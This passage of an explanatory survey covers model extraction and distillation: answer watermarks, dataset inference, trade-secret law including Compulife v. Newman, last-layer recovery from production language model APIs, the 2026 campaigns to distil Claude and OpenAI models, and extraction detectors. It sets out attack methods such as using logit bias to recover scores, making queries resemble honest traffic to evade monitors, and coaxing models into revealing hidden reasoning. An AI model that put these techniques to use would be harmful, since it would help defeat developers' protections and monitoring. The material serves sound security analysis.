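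The owner could claim with 95% confidence that a suspect model is a copy after querying it fewer than 100 times. That may be enough to start an investigation, but the test could wrongly flag up to one in 20 independent models. An owner who tested 20 innocent competitors would have up to a 64% chance of accusing at least one. More queries can lower this risk.

### Watermarking the answers

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) puts the watermark in the answers instead of in the target model. The service gives a wrong class for fewer than 0.5% of queries and records which ones. A secret key and the input determine whether the answer is wrong, so repeating a query gives the same result. A network trained on the answers memorises the wrong ones too. Each client sends different inputs, so the memorised errors can also show whose account supplied the training data.

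The copies kept nearly all of the watermark. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) lists results for four small classifiers, each copied by an attacker with plenty of suitable pictures. At its most accurate point in training, each copy reproduced 92% to 99% of the planted errors. Under the extraction attack from the PRADA paper, copies of a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier reproduced 100% and 98% of the planted errors, respectively.

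A chance match is very unlikely with enough planted errors. If the owner has 50, and a suspect model with ten classes has a one-in-ten chance of matching each, the probability that it matches at least half is about one in a trillion. But if 0.5% of responses contain a planted error, collecting 50 takes 10,000 queries. A 250-query attack would pick up about one, which is too few to prove copying. The method also works only if the copy can memorise isolated errors, which a logistic regression can't do.

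Szyller and colleagues examined several ways to remove the watermark. Training a network too small to memorise the errors worked, but made the network too inaccurate to be useful. Regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising exceptions, reduced the watermark in a few small networks, but the results varied greatly during training.

An attacker can also send slightly altered versions of each picture and discard the picture if the answers differ. To counter this, DAWN can decide whether to give a wrong answer based on a coarse summary of the picture that small changes don't affect.

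A dishonest owner could also accuse an innocent competitor by finding inputs on which their two models already disagree and presenting the competitor's answers as a watermark. Szyller and colleagues therefore require owners to register a cryptographic fingerprint of their model and of each client's watermark in a public record with reliable dates. A trusted judge then checks the suspect model against the registered watermark. A developer who had registered an independent model before the accuser registered theirs could refute the accusation.

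An owner could plant errors in a price calculator by adding a few cents to the quotes for some rare combinations of inputs and recording which ones. But planted errors can only expose a copy that the owner can query. If a spammer privately uses a copied spam filter to prepare messages, the original filter's owner can't test the copy.

### Dataset inference

*Dataset Inference* (2021) tests a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data, so the owner doesn't have to change the target or its answers. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from its training examples. A copy trained on the target's answers has a similar boundary, so its predictions should also be slightly more confident on the owner's examples than on comparable new ones.

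The difference is too small to show whether a single record was in the training data, but it becomes clear when the owner combines many records. In the paper's simplified mathematical model with 50,000 training examples, a test on one record would be right 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. A test that combined all the records would fail about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

The test assumes that the suspect had no other access to the data. If both companies had trained on the same public loan records, both models would show the same traces, and the owner might accuse an innocent competitor. The method therefore suits owners with private data. It can't protect hand-written rules, because they have no training data.

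### Reverse engineering and contracts

Proof that a model is a copy doesn't settle whether copying it was illegal. US trade-secret law prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or deception. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 states that reverse engineering is not an improper means. A company that buys a rival's machine may therefore take it apart to see how it works. Someone who pays for a model's predictions and studies them can argue that they are doing the same. The model's owner can reply that the customer bought only predictions and never possessed the model.

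Contract terms can prohibit what trade-secret law would otherwise allow. A service can require customers to agree not to use its answers to build a competing model, and can sue those who break the agreement. A contract claim is often simpler than a trade-secret claim because the owner doesn't have to prove that the model was secret. However, a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and an attacker who obtained the answers from someone else's logs may never have done so.

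Owners can claim information as a trade secret only if they take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Rate limits and monitoring help to show that the owner took such steps, even if they failed to stop the copying.

### Compulife v. Newman

The closest US case to the extraction of a rule-based system concerns life insurance quotes. Compulife's software generated quotes from a secret database of insurance rates, and the public could get the quotes on the website Term4Sale. A program run for competitors collected millions of these quotes, and Compulife alleged that the competitors used them on their own websites. Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024) notes that Term4Sale had no user agreement at the time and added one later.

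A magistrate judge first found no misappropriation, because anyone could obtain the quotes. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit set that decision aside in 2020. According to Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Solidifies Protection of Trade Secrets* (2020), the court held that harvesting the quotes was not automatically lawful just because they were publicly available. It distinguished between a person, who may enter one query after another, and a program that can collect far more than any person could.

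The lower court then found in Compulife's favour on the trade-secret claim, and the competitors appealed. In the appeal opinion, Judge Brasher (2024) described a dispute over a secret database, parts of which the competitors had allegedly taken. The appeals court upheld the finding of misappropriation. National Law Review's *Insuring Innovation* (2024) reports that the court also agreed that each defendant could be liable for the full damages, although some were more to blame than others. It sent a separate copyright claim back to the lower court. *High Court Urged To Take Up Web Scraping Trade Secret Spat* (Lidgett, 2024) reports that one of the defendants asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case in December 2024.

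The case suggests that offering answers to the public doesn't give everyone permission to reconstruct what produces them. But Compulife also accused its competitors of lying and hacking, so the ruling doesn't make all automated querying improper. The competitors had also copied part of a database, whereas an extractor usually infers a function from its answers. If legality depends on the number of queries, the attacks that need the fewest may carry the least legal risk, since a person could type the 41 queries needed to extract a logistic regression.

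### Trade secrets in the European Union

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is more explicit about reverse engineering. It lists observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product as a lawful way to acquire a secret if the product is publicly available, or if the person lawfully possesses it and has no valid legal duty that limits such study. This clearly covers a machine bought in a shop, but whether it covers a model on someone else's server is less clear, because customers can test the model but never possess it.

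The directive also prohibits acquiring a secret through conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. A European court could use this clause to reach the same result as in Compulife, but it would first have to decide whether mass querying is lawful testing or dishonest conduct. Compulife might also have had a claim in Europe that US law doesn't offer. Under the EU's 1996 Database Directive, a company that has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can prohibit others from extracting a substantial part of them, even if they are public.

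## How the threat differs for generative language models

A generative language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The result can be an essay or a working program, whereas a predictive model returns a class or a number.

People copy generative language models mainly by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes model extraction when an outsider does it to a model they can only query. The procedure resembles training an imitation of a classifier, but language models differ from classifiers in ways that matter to both attackers and owners.

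| | Predictive model | Generative language model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one answer | A class or a few numbers | Hundreds or thousands of tokens |
| Fidelity | Share of inputs with the same answer | No agreed measure for free text |
| Exact recovery | Easy for linear models, possible for some trees and small networks | The last layer only |
| What is worth copying | A decision function | Skills, such as programming |
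| What one answer teaches | How the target treats one input | A method that may work on other problems |
| Main defences | Fewer or rounded scores, query limits | Hidden reasoning, monitoring groups of accounts |

### Long answers with no single right version

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits of information, so a 500-token answer can carry up to about 8,300 bits, compared with one bit for a two-class label. The actual amount is much lower because much of any text is predictable, but the model's owner can't reduce it much further without making the answer less useful. A fraud score is still useful when rounded to two decimal places, but removing every third line of a generated program would make it useless.

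Fidelity is hard to define for free text. If a copy picks the same token as the target 99% of the time at each step, the chance that a 500-token answer matches completely is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, although the copy's answers may be just as good. The target may also answer the same prompt differently each time, because most services pick tokens partly at random. Researchers could compare the two models' token probabilities after the same text, but only if the service reveals them.

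In practice, developers test copies on benchmarks, which measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the target. Accuracy is enough for most of them, since a company that wants a programming assistant, for example, has no use for the target's mistakes. Fidelity still matters to someone who wants to use a copy to find prompts that get past the target's safeguards.

### From BERT classifiers to reasoning models

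The older account of extraction still fits language models that only classify. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a public language model that developers adapt to tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna and co-workers copied models of this kind using random sequences of words, adjusted a little for each task, instead of real text. The copies performed only slightly worse than their targets and took a few hundred dollars in queries to train. The attack relied on the target and the copy both starting from a public pretrained model. Similarly, Knockoff Nets works best between networks pretrained on the same photographs.

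*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested early chatbot copies, which had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and were trained on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters found them competitive with the original. More targeted tests showed that the copies had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that their training data hardly covered. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and the raters often missed the difference. In a copy of a classifier, comparable failings would have shown up as low fidelity.

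Gudibande and co-workers concluded that closing the gap would take either an impractical amount of imitation data or a stronger starting model. Copiers now have more imitation data and stronger starting models. They can also train on reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that recent models write out before they answer. A trace shows how the model broke a problem down, which a final answer often doesn't.

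In November 2026, OpenAI published a test of what a copied model gains from reasoning traces. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company trained two copies from the same base model, one on exact reasoning traces and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copy trained on traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. After both had some further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success, that copy still led when the models could reason at greatest length, but the copy trained on summaries led when reasoning budgets were small.

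A copy can therefore learn a good deal from summaries too. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that data easily obtained from current services could improve a copy's reasoning as much as full hidden traces do, once the copy had further reinforcement learning. The paper argues that most tests of defences stop too early, because they measure the copy straight after distillation. A real competitor would continue training, and could start with an approximate imitation and improve it through reinforcement learning.

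The two findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, which gave the second copy less opportunity to catch up, and its benchmarks covered only one field. Both results differ greatly from those of 2023, when imitation models mostly learned to sound correct.

### Recovering the last layer

Nobody has come close to calculating all the weights of a large language model from its outputs. The attacks that work on small ReLU networks depend on changing inputs by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with tokens, and they can't handle attention layers. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two commercial models by working backward from the output.

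Before picking a token, the model reduces the prompt to a list of h numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary, to give each token a raw score. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Llama 65B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. The rows of W are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "fish".

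| Hidden state (secret) | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Score for "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (4, −1) | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The score for "fish" is always the sum of the other two. If the three scores are coordinates in space, every answer lies on the same plane. An attacker who sees only the scores can work out that the hidden state has two numbers, because two answers are enough to calculate any other.

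The same method works on a large scale. If an attacker collects more than h lists of scores, the extra ones are combinations of those already collected, so the number of independent lists is h. Rounding errors make this count slightly inexact, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop in that variation. On five of six open models, the result was within one of the correct h. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

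The collected scores also reveal W, up to a symmetry. In the example, the attacker can use the first two answers as the columns of a matrix with rows (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4). These aren't the true weights, but a model with this last layer and suitably adjusted hidden states would give the same answers.

Commercial services didn't return every token's score. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more likely. Carlini and colleagues could recover all the scores by promoting four tokens at a time and comparing them with a fixed fifth. For a model with h = 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, collecting the roughly 102 million scores needed takes about 26 million queries. The queries were very short and cost only a few dollars in total.

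| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment and confirmed all five sizes. Carlini and colleagues carried out the full recovery only on ada and babbage, to keep the other models' weights secret.

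The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Such changes can also hinder customers with good reasons to adjust token probabilities, such as restricting answers to a permitted list. A milder option is to let customers adjust probabilities or read them, but not both in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

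In Llama 65B, the recovered layer would hold about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. It reveals the model's width, which hints at its overall size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to recover the layer before it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines how much more the scores reveal. Many models scale their hidden states to a fixed length before the last layer, which places the states on a sphere. The scores then lie on a stretched sphere, whose shape removes about half of the remaining uncertainty about W. The scores can also show that an earlier layer has a bottleneck, but this is far from recovering that layer's weights.

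### The campaigns of 2026

Distillation, unlike exact recovery, has become a large business. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes one campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. It also reports that OpenAI told the US Congress in a memo that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models.

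In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of having more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three sought to copy Claude's skills. MiniMax focused on programming and the use of software tools, and Moonshot focused on these as well as data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

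Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the developers bought access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A copy of a classifier goes out of date when the owner retrains the original, but someone copying a language model's skills can add the new model's answers to those already collected.

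Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Outsiders can't check this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips.

The US government made similar accusations. ASIS International quotes a White House memo alleging the use of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

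The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the American models it lists as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation the company had first observed in early July. The operators wanted the reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from customers. They manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign without offering hard evidence.

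### How much distillation explains

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation from November, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development during talks with US officials in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

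The two sides also disagree about how important distillation is. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The security agencies go further than the US official, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

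If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. The distilled text can't have replaced that training, and using it to build a better model still takes a strong base model and a lot of computing power.

A small amount of data can have a large effect late in training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had the answers translated and built a set of 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's largest open models. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

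The proper way to measure how much a target model's answers improved a copy is to compare the copy with a baseline trained without them, as with copied classifiers. Only the accused companies have the models and data to do this. Query counts show how much those companies wanted the answers, but don't measure the improvement.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers have also built products on Chinese open models. This differs from the alleged campaigns because the Chinese companies published those models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. But it does mean that American companies consider some Chinese models worth building on.

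### Monitoring accounts and traffic

Monitoring each account separately works no better for language models than for classifiers. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers. A single query reveals little, since a request for a careful data analysis looks the same whoever sends it. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by similar requests repeated across many accounts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

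Owners who find such a network can close all of its accounts. According to 新智元, OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of linked accounts a week. The number of bans doesn't show how much copying continues, because resellers replace the accounts they lose.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a monitor that judges 1,500 queries at a time, whether they come from one account or many. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can calculate how similar any two queries are. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy:

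average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within past honest queries − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If past honest queries have an average similarity of 0.50 and the new batch is just like them, the result is 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0. A batch of near-identical requests might have an average similarity of 0.80 to each other and 0.45 to the honest queries, which gives 0.80 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.40. The owner sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with each other, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

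Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 pairings of attack queries with honest ones and compared it with six other detectors they had adapted to the same task. The table shows the share of batches each method flagged for different numbers of attack queries. PRADA uses the distances between a client's queries, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far each query lies from the centre of the honest ones.

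| Attacker's share of the batch | New detector | Mahalanobis | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

A version of PRADA closer to its original form flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so it did no better than chance. Its assumption about distances between images doesn't hold for text.

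The new detector needs large batches. With only 100 queries per batch, it caught 1.2% of the batches in which the attacker sent 5% of the queries. It also needs a clean record of honest traffic. When 1% of the queries in that record came from attackers, the detection rate for batches with 5% attacker queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% of the record came from attackers, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest batches. An owner who discovers a campaign months after it began may already have a contaminated record.

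An attacker can choose queries that look more like those of honest users. In a test on a film-review classifier, this reduced detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. Liu and colleagues tried only two such strategies and acknowledge that stronger ones may exist.

The honest queries in these tests were mostly inputs to a single task, such as film reviews or news articles. Attack queries made from Wikipedia text stand out more among film reviews than a request for a program would among millions of similar requests. Only one group of honest queries came from real chatbot users, and it was limited to medicine. The results are therefore better evidence about attacks of the BERT era than about the campaigns of 2026.

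A service with 150 million queries a day would check 100,000 batches of 1,500 queries each. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it would get about 300 false alarms a day, and an alarm wouldn't identify which queries in the batch caused it. A campaign that made up one in a thousand of the service's queries would be far too diluted to detect. The owner would first have to group accounts by a feature such as payment method or reseller, then run the test on each group.

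The three US agencies also recommend monitoring, and they advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This is the same idea as giving false answers to unusual inputs, and it carries the same risk, since an honest customer mistaken for a copier might receive a program with a deliberate flaw. The agencies also report that copiers check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. Watermarks and contract terms can help prove copying afterwards, as with classifiers.

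### Hiding the reasoning

A classifier's owner can withhold scores and return only the label. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to hide the reasoning trace and show a summary. OpenAI's November post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, presents this as a safety measure. The company says it also trains its models to refuse requests for their traces, uses filters to check outputs for leaked reasoning, and detects coordinated campaigns.

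OpenAI had six AI models try to extract hidden reasoning. According to 新智元, their average success rate for reasoning from an earlier turn of the conversation fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current turn, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

These are large improvements against the attacks OpenAI tried, but a new kind of attack could do better, and copiers can make many attempts. At a success rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would yield 2,000 traces. By comparison, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started with about 5,000 answers.

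More fundamentally, copiers may not need the exact traces. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, which produces new explanations without exposing any hidden ones. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to approximately reconstruct the reasoning. But customers often have good reasons to want an explanation, so an owner can't withhold all such information. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that analyse many queries together may be more effective.

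Hiding a model's reasoning can also harm honest customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise models that carry out long tasks on their own. The trace often gives the first sign that such a task is going wrong, though it isn't always reliable. Without it, a customer may notice the problem only after the model has deleted something. Hiding a trace can therefore remove a safety check, a more serious harm than the loss of precision from rounding a classifier's scores.

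### Whether copies lose the original's safeguards

Anthropic argues that illegally distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop the original from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it reports no measurements. The claim is more plausible for some safeguards than for others.

A hosted model has safeguards outside the model, such as input and output filters and staff who close the accounts of people who misuse it. Distillation can't transfer these safeguards, so whoever runs the copy would have to build new ones.

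The original model has also learned to refuse dangerous requests, which a copy can learn only from examples. Someone who collects millions of answers about programming will see few refusals and will probably remove them as useless for training. But a copy trained on a broad range of conversations may pick up some of the original's caution. Gudibande and co-workers found that their imitations of ChatGPT produced less toxic text than the same models did before imitation training. Their 2023 finding concerned offensive language from small models, so it doesn't show that a modern copy would refuse to help with a weapon.

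The copy's developer can also add its own safety training, as developers do for models built without distillation. If the developer then publishes the weights, anyone can remove the refusals with further training, as with any open model. Distillation adds to the danger mainly because it may give an open model skills that it would otherwise have acquired later or not at all. 新智元 reports that in OpenAI's experiment, copies trained only on defensive security tasks also acquired general skills that are useful for attacks.

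Researchers could test the claim by sending the same dangerous requests to the original, the copy, and the copy's base model. If the copy refused less often than its base model, distillation would have removed safeguards. If it refused equally often but gave more capable help when it complied, distillation would instead have transferred skills.
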